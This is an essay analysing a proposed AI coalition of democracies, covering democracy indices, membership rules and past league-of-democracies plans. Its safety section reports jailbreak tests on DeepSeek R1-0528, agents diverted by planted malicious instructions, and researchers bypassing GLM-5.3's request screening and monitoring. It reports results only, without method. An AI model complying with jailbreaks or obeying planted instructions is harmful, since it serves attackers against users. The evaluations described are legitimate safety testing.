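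Amodei's proposed limits have the same gap, since his outright bans on mass surveillance and propaganda apply only at home. Foreigners would have to rely on the international taboo he hopes for.

In the 2026 war with Iran, for example, an attack reportedly killed around 120 children, whose families cannot vote in American elections. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, recounts how journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in the attack. He said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

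Yet he faced the question in public, and that is also a kind of accountability. Foreigners benefit from a free press even when it wasn't designed for them. In 2004 American journalists published photographs of soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and military courts later convicted eleven soldiers. But voters re-elected the president about six months after the photographs appeared. Democratic institutions protect outsiders to some extent, but only when citizens hear how outsiders are treated and care enough to act.

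These checks may also be too slow. National elections usually come years apart, and a major court case can take years. If a lead in AI grows as quickly as Amodei expects, a government could do a great deal with it before voters or courts can respond. Military secrecy adds to the delay, because reporters and judges cannot correct what they do not know about. The argument also depends on these institutions staying healthy, which nobody can take for granted in the United States now.

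### Do companies in democracies take more care?

Powerful AI could do great harm without any government intending it, if a developer loses control of a model or lets criminals use it. Anthropic argues that American laboratories are better at preventing this. It reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

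Tests of the models support the same conclusion. In 2025 CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training, on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those running on American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from a user's task.

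In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given such a reason before. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past these protections in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

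Fasano and colleagues published their test through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed in a more independent test by two government bodies, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI. But the government testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, so their results cannot show whether the American safeguards are better than Kimi K3's.

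In the broadest recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
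| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7, but Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart. Mistral comes last despite being based in a democracy with some of the world's strictest AI rules, and both Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms. Anyone choosing a careful developer would therefore learn more from knowing which company it is than from knowing its country's form of government.

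The scores partly measure how much companies disclose. The institute relies mostly on public information and says it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer its survey, so they may do safety work the graders never saw. Good disclosure also does not guarantee firm promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

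China's laws complicate the comparison further. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The US Congress has passed no equivalent. AI Safety in China, a Concordia AI newsletter, reported that China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to call for better monitoring of AI risks. China also bans companies from offering virtual partners to minors, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

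How useful a testing law is depends on what it tests for. To pass the Chinese assessment, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values," avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A model could pass because it refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square and still help someone break into a hospital's computers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, because the Party's political goals remain central to it. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

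Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, similarly reports that Chinese authorities focus more on politically sensitive content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance. Voluntary commitments have not made up for this. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them by 2025, though it adds that compliance was patchy worldwide.

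Chinese officials seem to be paying more attention to the gravest risks. The first version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second was far more detailed and called for a national system of safety assessment. AI Safety in China reported that around the end of 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was not near. By September 2026, China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and biological risks, and a third version of the framework was out. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department by mid-October, according to AI Safety in China.

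On the available evidence, leading American companies take more care than their Chinese competitors, but it is much less clear that democracy is the reason. Lawsuits, whistleblowers and independent researchers put pressure on American companies, and a free society makes all three easier. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have far more money and chips than any Chinese start-up, and they keep their weights secret, which makes safeguards easier to maintain. Some people told Asia Society that American limits on compute leave Chinese laboratories less able to test their models. If they are right, export controls cause part of the safety gap that Anthropic cites as a reason to tighten them.

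### Denying autocracies a lead is not the same as giving democracies one

Even if China's government should not have the world's most powerful AI, it does not follow that a coalition of democracies should. Power might instead stay roughly balanced, or several governments might jointly control the most dangerous systems.

The argument about human enforcers supports keeping AI from autocracies, but its only reason to trust a democracy is that other checks on the government would remain. The safety evidence supports keeping dangerous models away from careless developers, which in 2026 included xAI and Mistral as well as DeepSeek. Companies should therefore have to meet the same safety standard wherever they are based.

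Accountability is the only positive reason to put a democracy in charge, and it is a better reason for that country's citizens than for anyone else. Research on democratic peace supports spreading the lead among several democracies, because they are unlikely to fight each other, but it offers no assurance to the states behind them.

The case for denying China a lead supports seeking one for democracies only if someone will gain a decisive lead whatever anyone does. Amodei's worry about runaway advantages comes close to this claim. If he is right, democracies need only be more trustworthy than the Chinese Communist Party, and their courts, elections and newspapers are enough to make them so. But if a rough balance of power can last, the reasons to oppose Chinese dominance are also reasons to be wary of anyone else's.

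## Which states would count as democracies?

A coalition of democracies needs a rule for which states count as democracies. The United States would probably lead the coalition, but by one widely used standard it is no longer a liberal democracy. Researchers and governments rely mostly on ratings from V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU. All three lowered their ratings of the United States in their 2026 editions, and they put India in three quite different categories.

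### How the ratings work

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It draws on more than 4,200 academics and other experts, who answer questions about countries they know well. They might rate from 0 to 4 how hard a government tries to censor the media. Several experts answer each question, and a statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for the fact that some rate more harshly than others. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), 61% of the experts were born in the main country they rate or live there.

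V-Dem turns the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its electoral index (E) covers the fairness of elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials really hold power, and freedom of speech and association. Its liberal component (C) covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and how far courts and the legislature restrain the government. The Liberal Democracy Index (L) combines the two:

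L = 0.25 × E¹·⁵⁸⁵ + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E¹·⁵⁸⁵ × C

The United States has an electoral index (E) of 0.74 and a liberal component (C) of 0.75, which gives an overall score (L) of about 0.575. V-Dem publishes 0.57 because it works from unrounded figures. The formula's last term multiplies the two parts, so good courts only partly make up for poor elections. Singapore has a slightly higher liberal component than the United States, at 0.77, but its electoral index is only 0.43, so its overall score is 0.36.

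A separate scheme built on the same data, Regimes of the World, sorts states into four types:

- *Closed autocracies* hold no multiparty elections for the executive.
- *Electoral autocracies* hold them, but without enough freedom or fairness for the result to be democratic.
- *Electoral democracies* score above 0.5 on the electoral index and pass separate checks that their elections are multiparty, free and fair.
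- *Liberal democracies* also score above 0.8 on the liberal component and pass further checks on access to justice and the predictable enforcement of laws.

Freedom House, a non-profit organisation in Washington, rates the rights people have in practice. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives each country up to four points on each of 25 indicators, with a maximum of 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Outside analysts propose the scores, regional specialists check them, and Freedom House staff agree the final scores with both groups. China scores −2 for political rights because Freedom House also deducts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a region.

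No single total score separates Free countries from Partly Free ones. Political rights and civil liberties carry equal weight, but political rights has fewer possible points, so each of its points counts for more. Lesotho and the Dominican Republic both have 67 points in total, but Lesotho has 31 for political rights and is Free, while the Dominican Republic has 27 and is Partly Free.

EIU, a forecasting business in the same group as *The Economist*, rates 167 countries and territories in its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026). It rates each on elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties, then averages the five ratings into a score out of 10. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, a country scoring above 8 is a full democracy, 6 to 8 a flawed democracy, 4 to 6 a hybrid regime, and below 4 authoritarian.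 Since participation and culture make up two-fifths of the score, a country can lose marks because its citizens are apathetic, which has little to do with whether its government would misuse AI.

Of the three, V-Dem is the most open about its margins of error. Its score of 0.57 for the United States has a standard deviation of 0.054, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.46 and 0.68. V-Dem counts 87 democracies, but the number could be from 74 to 95 because of uncertainty about countries near the line between democracy and autocracy. Freedom House and EIU publish their headline scores without such ranges, though their experts face the same difficulties.

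The cut-offs can also separate similar countries. Canada and Italy both score 0.87 on the liberal component, and Canada has the better electoral score. Yet Italy counts as a liberal democracy and Canada does not, presumably because Canada narrowly fails one of the further checks. In a commentary printed in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between the types "arbitrary" and point out that countries of different types may be quite similar. V-Dem's steering committee does not officially endorse the four-way scheme, though a coalition that wanted a simple yes or no would probably use it first.

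### Twelve states and three tests

The table applies three possible entry tests to twelve states that matter for AI because of their chips, models, money, talent or market. The loose test is V-Dem's "electoral democracy" classification, the strict one is its "liberal democracy" classification, and the third is a "Free" rating in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. "Borderline" marks cases where V-Dem judges that measurement error could change the result.

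| State | Electoral index | Liberal component | Electoral democracy? | Liberal democracy? | Freedom House score and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.83 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes | 97, Free |
| Japan | 0.82 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | 96, Free |
| Taiwan | 0.80 | 0.89 | Yes | Yes | 93, Free |
| South Korea | 0.82 | 0.91 | Yes | Yes | 83, Free |
| France | 0.86 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes, borderline | 89, Free |
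| United Kingdom | 0.77 | 0.90 | Yes | No, borderline | 92, Free |
| United States | 0.74 | 0.75 | Yes | No, borderline | 81, Free |
| Israel | 0.69 | 0.85 | Yes | No, borderline | 73, Free |
| Singapore | 0.43 | 0.77 | No | No | 48, Partly Free |
| India | 0.38 | 0.58 | No | No | 62, Partly Free |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.10 | 0.26 | No | No | 18, Not Free |
| China | 0.07 | 0.14 | No | No | 9, Not Free |

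The loose test and Freedom House's "Free" status select the same eight states, and both exclude India, Singapore, the UAE and China. Because the two measures come from organisations with different methods, their agreement suggests that the loose test would be fairly robust for this group.

The strict test also excludes the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. The five remaining states hold much of the supply chain for advanced chips but would lack the leading American chip designers and AI companies. A coalition limited to V-Dem's liberal democracies could make the hardware for frontier AI but would have to buy the AI itself from a non-member.

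Excluding India has a different drawback. India has about twice as many people as the eight states that pass the loose test combined, so a coalition without it could hardly claim to represent most of the people who vote in competitive elections. Admitting India would require either a lower threshold or a measure that gives India a higher score. Lowering the threshold on V-Dem's electoral index would admit Singapore before India.

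### The United States and India in the 2026 editions

V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025, the largest one-year drop in records going back to 1789. The country fell from 20th to 51st out of 179, and V-Dem moved it from liberal to electoral democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The score fell mainly because V-Dem's experts thought Congress had become unlikely to investigate or even question unlawful acts by the president. The measure of legislative checks fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the measure of judicial checks fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

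The score could still rise or fall substantially. V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when a country holds them, so the 2025 score relies on the 2024 vote, which V-Dem judged free and fair. The November 2026 midterms will first affect the score in the edition due in 2027.

Freedom House lowered the United States' score by three points to 81 because of deadlock in Congress, the president's growing use of unilateral power, pressure on free speech and weaker safeguards against corruption. The country has lost 12 points since 2005 but remains comfortably Free. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* reports that EIU's score for the country fell from 7.85 to 7.65. EIU has classed the United States as a flawed democracy since 2016 and credits the courts with preventing a larger fall.

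The United States therefore fell by 18% of V-Dem's scale, 3% of Freedom House's and 2% of EIU's in the same year. The Polity Project, a less prominent rater, went further, writing in January 2025 that the United States was no longer a democracy and stood "at the cusp of autocracy". Polity has lacked steady funding and no longer updates its ratings every year, so it would make a poor basis for membership, but anyone who wanted to exclude the United States could cite it.

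V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU disagree more about how to classify India than about which direction it is moving. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, and India's score of 0.38 on its electoral index is more than two standard deviations below the threshold for democracy. Freedom House has rated India Partly Free since 2020. The EIU cut India's score by 0.33, one of its largest reductions of the year, but still classifies it as a flawed democracy, with a score of about 7.

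Freedom House keeps a separate list of electoral democracies, which includes 106 of 195 countries according to Democracy Without Borders. To be listed, a country needs at least 20 points for political rights, 30 for civil liberties and a reasonable score for elections. India has 31 points in each of the first two categories, and Freedom House has long rated its elections highly. Two respected organisations can therefore use almost the same term but disagree about whether it applies to India, the world's most populous country.

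Much of this difference comes from where each index puts freedom of speech. V-Dem includes a free press and free association in its electoral index, on the reasoning that a vote means little if the opposition cannot organise or be heard. Freedom House counts most of these freedoms as civil liberties, so India can do badly on them and still do well on political rights. Both approaches are defensible. A coalition that cares mainly about whether voters can remove a government might prefer Freedom House's, but one worried about surveillance and censorship has good reason to prefer V-Dem's.

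### Do experts exaggerate the decline?

Most evidence of worldwide backsliding, in which elected governments gradually weaken democratic institutions, comes from experts' judgements. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at more objective indicators, such as how well ruling parties do in elections, since leaders who rig the system in their favour should lose less often. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade.

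Little and Meng considered two explanations for the mismatch. Experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they kept reading that democracy was in trouble, or leaders might have turned to subtler ways of undermining democracy that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but they thought the existing evidence did not justify claims of major backsliding. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a commentary sympathetic to their argument, gives the example of Ukraine, where V-Dem recorded a decline under a government that held relatively free elections, allowed varied media and arrested no opposition leaders.

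V-Dem researchers tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide affects their own experts' judgements of individual countries. For *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 experts, about a fifth of those working for the project in 2024. Of these, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half about the global trend before asking about the expert's own country, and asked the other half in the reverse order. If pessimism affected their judgements, the first group should have rated their own countries' trends lower.

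Their average was slightly lower, at 0.31 compared with 0.35 in the other group, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more improvement. A difference that small could be chance. The researchers also asked about the quality of local restaurants, and there the gloomy mood did lower the average, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can be put in a bad mood without it affecting their judgement of the subject they know best.

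That is encouraging but does not rule out a modest bias. The margin of error on the democracy question includes an effect of up to 0.11, which is larger than the measured effect on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a much weaker influence than years of alarming news, which both groups had already absorbed. On American democracy, Helmke and Rau, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for the suspected bias in 19 rounds of surveys of academics and the public and found no sign of it, though they could not test the hypothesis directly.

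The principal investigators take a middle position in their commentary: they defend V-Dem's data but think the annual report overstates the global decline. Liberal Democracy Index scores for 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change between 2024 and 2025. The investigators do not doubt the United States' decline, which they call "the big story".

The dispute over bias probably doesn't affect whether India or China would qualify. A bias would have to be very large to explain why India is 0.12 below the line for electoral democracy, and no plausible bias could turn China into a democracy. The United States is a closer case. Its score on the liberal component is 0.05 short of the 0.8 that a liberal democracy needs, which is less than one standard deviation, so slightly more generous experts might put it back over that line. Under the strict test, the most important membership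 question, whether the United States qualifies, would then depend on a difference smaller than the margin of error.

### Rules for joining, judging and leaving

Amodei's June 2026 essay does not define democracy or choose a way to measure it, and none of its six operating goals mentions elections. American law does not yet include several safeguards he wants members to have. He notes, for example, that US agencies can still buy data on Americans in bulk from private companies and analyse it. If the coalition applied these standards to every member from the start, the United States would have to change its laws before it could join, even as a founder.

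The simplest rule would be a fixed list of members chosen by the founders, much as the United States chose whom to invite to its Summit for Democracy. Companies could plan around a list, and no member would lose access to chips because a few experts revised their ratings. But the founders could include friendly governments with poor democratic records and leave out democracies they found inconvenient. A member would also stay on the list after it stopped being democratic.

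A threshold treats states more equally, since any country above it can join. How stable membership would be depends on the threshold. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free since. By contrast, the number of countries V-Dem rated as liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. A strict threshold could be disruptive. V-Dem downgraded South Korea to electoral democracy in its 2025 edition, after the president briefly imposed martial law, and restored it a year later. A coalition that automatically required liberal democracy status would have suspended South Korea, home of the two leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, for a year.

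The coalition could limit abrupt changes in membership by averaging several years' scores or by requiring a lower score to stay than to join. Suppose members needed a three-year average of at least 0.65 on the Liberal Democracy Index. The United States scored 0.79, 0.75 and 0.57 in the last three years, an average of 0.70, so it would pass now. To pass again next year, it would need to score at least 0.63.

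But smoothing would add to the delay in the scores. V-Dem's reports come out in March and cover the previous calendar year, so if a government had seized control of the courts in January 2026, the scores would first reflect it in March 2027. That 14-month delay is already longer than America's current lead in AI. A coalition that shares frontier chips would need a way to respond to an emergency before the next report.

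Someone also has to judge which states qualify. Leaving this to V-Dem or Freedom House would keep the decision away from interested governments, but both are small organisations whose experts never agreed to decide who gets advanced chips. Governments would have strong reasons to lobby the organisations, intimidate their local experts or cut their funding. Freedom House has long received much of its money from the US government, which would invite suspicion even though it has lowered the United States' score. India would probably reject either organisation, since its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed such raters in 2021 as self-appointed custodians of the world.

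Members could instead vote on which states count as democracies, but they would find it hard to vote against an ally they depend on. A panel of judges from several member states, using published indices as evidence, would be more independent than voting members and could act before the next annual index came out. Members would still have to accept its rulings about their own courts and elections, but Amodei wants each nation to keep full authority over its own affairs.

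The penalty for a member that fails the test matters as much as the test itself. The coalition could stop new chip deliveries or close access to models that it hosts, and reopen both if the country later passed the test. But the country would still have the chips and model weights it had already received, which is the problem O'Keefe raised. Suspending a member in stages would therefore work better than expelling it in a single decision, especially if members received the most sensitive technology last.

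Existing organisations have suspended undemocratic members only when they could do without them. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras after its 2009 coup and readmitted it in 2011. The European Union cannot expel a member, and it can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the others agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached EU values. The European Parliament began that process against Hungary in 2018. Hungary still had its vote at the end of 2025, when V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy, though the EU had withheld billions of euros from it.

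An AI coalition would have even more trouble, because several of its members have something the others cannot replace. If the Netherlands fell below the line and the coalition expelled it, the remaining members would risk losing their only source of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch would also no longer have a duty to keep those machines from China. The United States would still have some control, since the machines contain American parts, but the threat of expulsion would be hard to believe. Threats to expel Taiwan or South Korea would also be hard to believe, because the other members need Taiwan's chip factories and South Korea's memory chips.

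A democracy test would be hardest to enforce against the United States. If it breached the test, the other members could respond only by withholding chipmaking machines, chips and memory from their largest customer, which also protects some of them militarily. Expulsion would be a credible threat against a member that needs the coalition more than the coalition needs it, such as a small democracy that rents its computing power. The test would therefore bind the members least able to do harm with AI, while the most powerful member would judge its own compliance.

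## What became of earlier plans for a league of democracies?

Between 2000 and 2008, American officials, scholars and a presidential candidate proposed four plans for a worldwide group of democracies. Only the Community of Democracies was created, and it has had little influence. The planners had to decide who could join, what members would do together and what would happen when the United Nations disagreed, and an AI coalition would face the same problems.

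### A declaration that Qatar could sign

The Community of Democracies began in Warsaw in June 2000, when foreign ministers from about 100 countries met at the invitation of Poland, the United States, India and five other governments. In *Towards a "Community of Democracies"*, the organisers opened the meeting to all countries "committed to pursuing a democratic path", so a government could qualify by stating its intentions. The Community's *Warsaw Declaration* (2000) lists 106 participants, including Russia, Egypt and Qatar. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had never faced an opponent in a presidential vote, and Qatar's emir had overthrown his father five years earlier.

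The ministers endorsed 19 principles, among them free elections, independent courts and civilian control of the armed forces. They also promised to protect electronic communications from arbitrary interference, which is close to what Amodei now wants coalition members to promise about AI. Signing carried little risk because the Community could not check compliance or punish anyone. The ministers agreed to share experience, support new democracies and form caucuses inside existing organisations. They affirmed the UN Charter and promised not to interfere in one another's internal affairs.

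France and Honduras refused to sign even this declaration. According to RFE/RL (2000), the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, objected that others could interpret the text as a commitment to intervene in foreign states in the name of democracy. The declaration does not mention intervention, but NATO had bombed Yugoslavia without Security Council approval a year before.

Critics later disagreed about why the Community achieved so little. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay, who had both worked on President Clinton's National Security Council staff, blamed the inclusion of autocracies. They noted in *Democracies of the World, Unite* (The American Interest, 2007) that Bahrain and Jordan were still attending in 2005. Thomas Carothers, a scholar of democracy promotion at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the few autocracies made little difference. He argued in *An Unwanted League* (2008) that most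 democracies were unwilling to follow the United States in challenging other countries' sovereignty.

The events in Warsaw fit Carothers's explanation better. India and other democracies convened the meeting and accepted the promise of non-interference, and the French government found the text too intrusive. A stricter entry test would have excluded Qatar but would not have changed what India or France wanted.

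### Acting without the Security Council

The next plans came after the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 without Security Council authorisation. They claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but found none. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane wanted to let states act early against grave threats without giving powerful states an excuse to attack whomever they liked. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they proposed to hold accountable both the states that argued for using force and those that argued against it.

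A state that wanted to use force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body review its conduct afterwards. That body would check whether the state's claims had been accurate and its use of force proportionate, and would also hold the states that had opposed action to account. Either side could face sanctions, depending on the findings. Because a strong state might refuse to pay compensation, it could place assets in escrow with a third party beforehand. To prevent it from vetoing the review, the Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that nine of its 15 members could carry them without any veto.

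Under these rules, the United States might have deposited money before it invaded Iraq. When it found no weapons, it could have lost the money and much of its say in running Iraq. If it had found an arsenal, France and Russia, which opposed the war, could have faced penalties instead.

A coalition of democracies is only a fallback in this scheme. If the Council blocked a proposal, the state could take its case to the coalition, which would have its own checks before and after any use of force. A second forum might also make permanent members more reluctant to veto a well-founded case.

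Buchanan and Keohane later turned against this fallback. They still expected established democracies to make relatively good decisions, because a free press and an active opposition expose bad arguments. But democratic leaders answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners a mistaken intervention would hurt. China and Russia would probably regard the coalition as a hostile alliance, which could damage cooperation on trade and climate change. Buchanan and Keohane came to prefer agreements in which a fragile democracy authorises particular states, in advance, to intervene if someone overthrows its government by force.

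The Princeton Project on National Security produced a bolder plan. After consulting some 400 people over more than two years, its directors, John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter of Princeton University, proposed a "Concert of Democracies" in 2006. Dawn's *New strategy proposed to replace UN* (2006) reported that countries would select themselves by making strict pledges about elections and other democratic institutions. Members would work through existing organisations where possible, but they could act themselves if the UN did not, and a supermajority of them could authorise force. Slaughter said the Concert could press the UN to reform or, if that failed, possibly replace it. She and Ikenberry also wanted democracies to keep their military predominance, much as Amodei did in 2024.

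Daalder and Lindsay set the strictest entry test when they proposed their own Concert in 2007. Members needed free and fair elections, legally guaranteed political and civil rights, and democratic habits so deep that a return to autocracy was practically unthinkable. They thought about 60 countries qualified, including India, Israel, the Philippines and South Africa. The third condition can't be measured, though, and V-Dem now classes India as an electoral autocracy.

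Daalder and Lindsay's Concert would have had a permanent secretariat, a budget and regular summits. Members would coordinate their diplomacy, intelligence and military deployments, and might eventually train their forces together. They would remove tariffs on one another's goods, to give other countries an economic reason to become democracies. At the UN they would agree on common positions before important votes, as regional groups do. Daalder and Lindsay hoped this would push the UN to reform, but they did not want the Concert to need the UN's permission.

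They argued that this independence was legitimate because most UN members do not represent the people they rule. In their view, a majority of states is therefore weak evidence of what most people want, and the approval of 60 elected governments should count for more than the approval of many autocrats. This is a good reason not to treat a Security Council veto as the will of humanity. But the Concert would often have made decisions about people in autocracies, and 60 foreign governments do not represent them either.

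Senator John McCain made the idea famous. While running for president, he called for a "League of Democracies" in *McCain Remarks* (McCain, 2007), a speech written for the Hoover Institution. He mentioned that the world had more than 100 electoral democracies but gave no test for membership. The League would relieve suffering in places like Darfur when the UN failed to, impose sanctions on Iran, and pressure the rulers of Burma and Zimbabwe whether or not Moscow and Beijing agreed. Members would get unimpeded access to one another's markets. McCain said the League would complement the UN, though most of his examples involved bypassing it.

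### Other democracies did not want it

By May 2008, Carothers had found almost no support for a league outside the United States. He thought its supporters had misunderstood that a country's region, economic needs and history usually influence its foreign policy more than its political system does. Brazil, India and South Africa disagreed deeply with Washington about intervention, and joining a league would not have changed their minds. Leaving them out would have made the league "hollow". Some of Europe's oldest democracies had also opposed the invasion of Iraq.

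The United States also needed help from autocracies. Carothers noted that Qatar had overseen negotiations in Lebanon and that Russia would be crucial to any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Charles Kupchan, a professor at Georgetown University, agreed in *Minor League, Major Problems* (Foreign Affairs, 2008) that a league would bring few benefits. He wanted democracies to build wider partnerships with China, Russia and the Persian Gulf states.

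A vote that July supported Carothers's argument. The Security Council considered sanctions on Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe, one of the cases McCain had named. China and Russia vetoed them. South Africa also voted against them and Indonesia abstained, although both were democracies. In 2009, India, Brazil and South Africa defended the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states may step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. They seem to have objected less to the principle than to letting an American-led group decide when to apply it. Brazil and India also held the first BRIC summit with Russia and China that year, and South Africa soon joined the group.

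The league's supporters had replies to most of these objections. Some critics thought it would be too hard to decide which countries were democracies. In *The Case for a League of Democracies*, the foreign policy writer Robert Kagan (2008) answered that the European Union did this whenever it considered a new member, and that a league could borrow its criteria. He also pointed out that NATO had already acted in Kosovo when the Security Council was deadlocked, and argued that a league that included India and Brazil would have more legitimacy than NATO.

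Lindsay replied to Carothers in *The Case for a Concert of Democracies* (2009). He accepted that democracies have different interests, but argued that they are better at settling their disputes because they trust one another to keep their word. He added that they could belong to the Concert and still cooperate with Beijing, as NATO members already did. He warned that there was "no surer way" to kill the Concert than to use it to contain China or Russia, because other democracies would not go along. He also advised members to begin with easier tasks, such as coordinating development aid, and leave humanitarian intervention for later.

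In *Democracies must work in concert*, Ikenberry and Slaughter (2008) tried to separate their plan from McCain's, saying they did not want an exclusive club. Their Concert would bring countries like India and Brazil into global decisions sooner and would insist on including China in a larger G8. It would also restrain the United States. They argued that if Washington had taken its plan to invade Iraq to a Concert, the opposition of friendly democracies would have carried more weight with American voters than the Security Council's did.

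That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the original plan. Americans heard that a concert would let them act when the UN refused approval, and other countries that it would make the United States listen to them. A concert that listened to India and South Africa would have rejected much of what McCain wanted to do.

McCain lost the election, but several supporters of a concert of democracies went to work for the winner, Barack Obama. Slaughter became head of policy planning at the State Department and Daalder became ambassador to NATO. The Obama administration still did not create a concert. During the financial crisis, it made the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, the main forum for economic cooperation. The world's great democracies did not want a league, and Kagan had written that one would form only if they did.

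### The idea moves into technology

By 2020 American politicians had grown more worried about China and revived the idea. Mike Pompeo, Donald Trump's secretary of state, suggested "a new alliance of democracies", and Joe Biden promised to convene one of his own. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2020) warned that a new club would sound appealing but be counterproductive in practice. The Atlantic Council's *An Alliance of Democracies* (2021) supported the idea, arguing that democracies together were more powerful than China and other autocracies but lacked the institutions to use that power.

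In May 2020, *The Times* reported that the British government wanted ten democracies, the G7 plus Australia, India and South Korea, to develop alternatives to 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Boris Johnson invited the three extra countries and South Africa to the 2021 G7 summit in Cornwall, but the proposed "D10" never became an organisation. The guests joined the G7 in a statement on open societies, which condemned politically motivated internet shutdowns. India signed it, although the campaign group Access Now had counted 109 shutdowns there in 2020, more than in the rest of the world combined.

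Jared Cohen, who ran a technology unit at Google, and Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, proposed a broader group in *Foreign Affairs* in late 2020. Its members, which they called "techno-democracies," would have strong technology sectors, advanced economies and a commitment to liberal democracy. Twelve countries would begin by meeting informally to share information and coordinate policy on issues such as supply chains and technical standards. The twelve included India, Israel, Finland and Sweden but neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan. Two years later the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, and the two most important foreign suppliers were ASML, which is Dutch, and TSMC, which is Taiwanese. Choosing members by their general strength in technology had left out the countries that mattered most for chips.

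Biden held his first Summit for Democracy by video in December 2021 and invited about 110 governments. His administration published no criteria for choosing them. Freedom House then rated 77 of them Free, 31 Partly Free and three (Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) Not Free. The administration left out Singapore and two NATO allies, Hungary and Turkey, but invited Pakistan, which declined. Critics concluded that American interests had influenced the list at least as much as democracy had. Hungary, the only EU member left out, retaliated by blocking a joint EU contribution to the summit.

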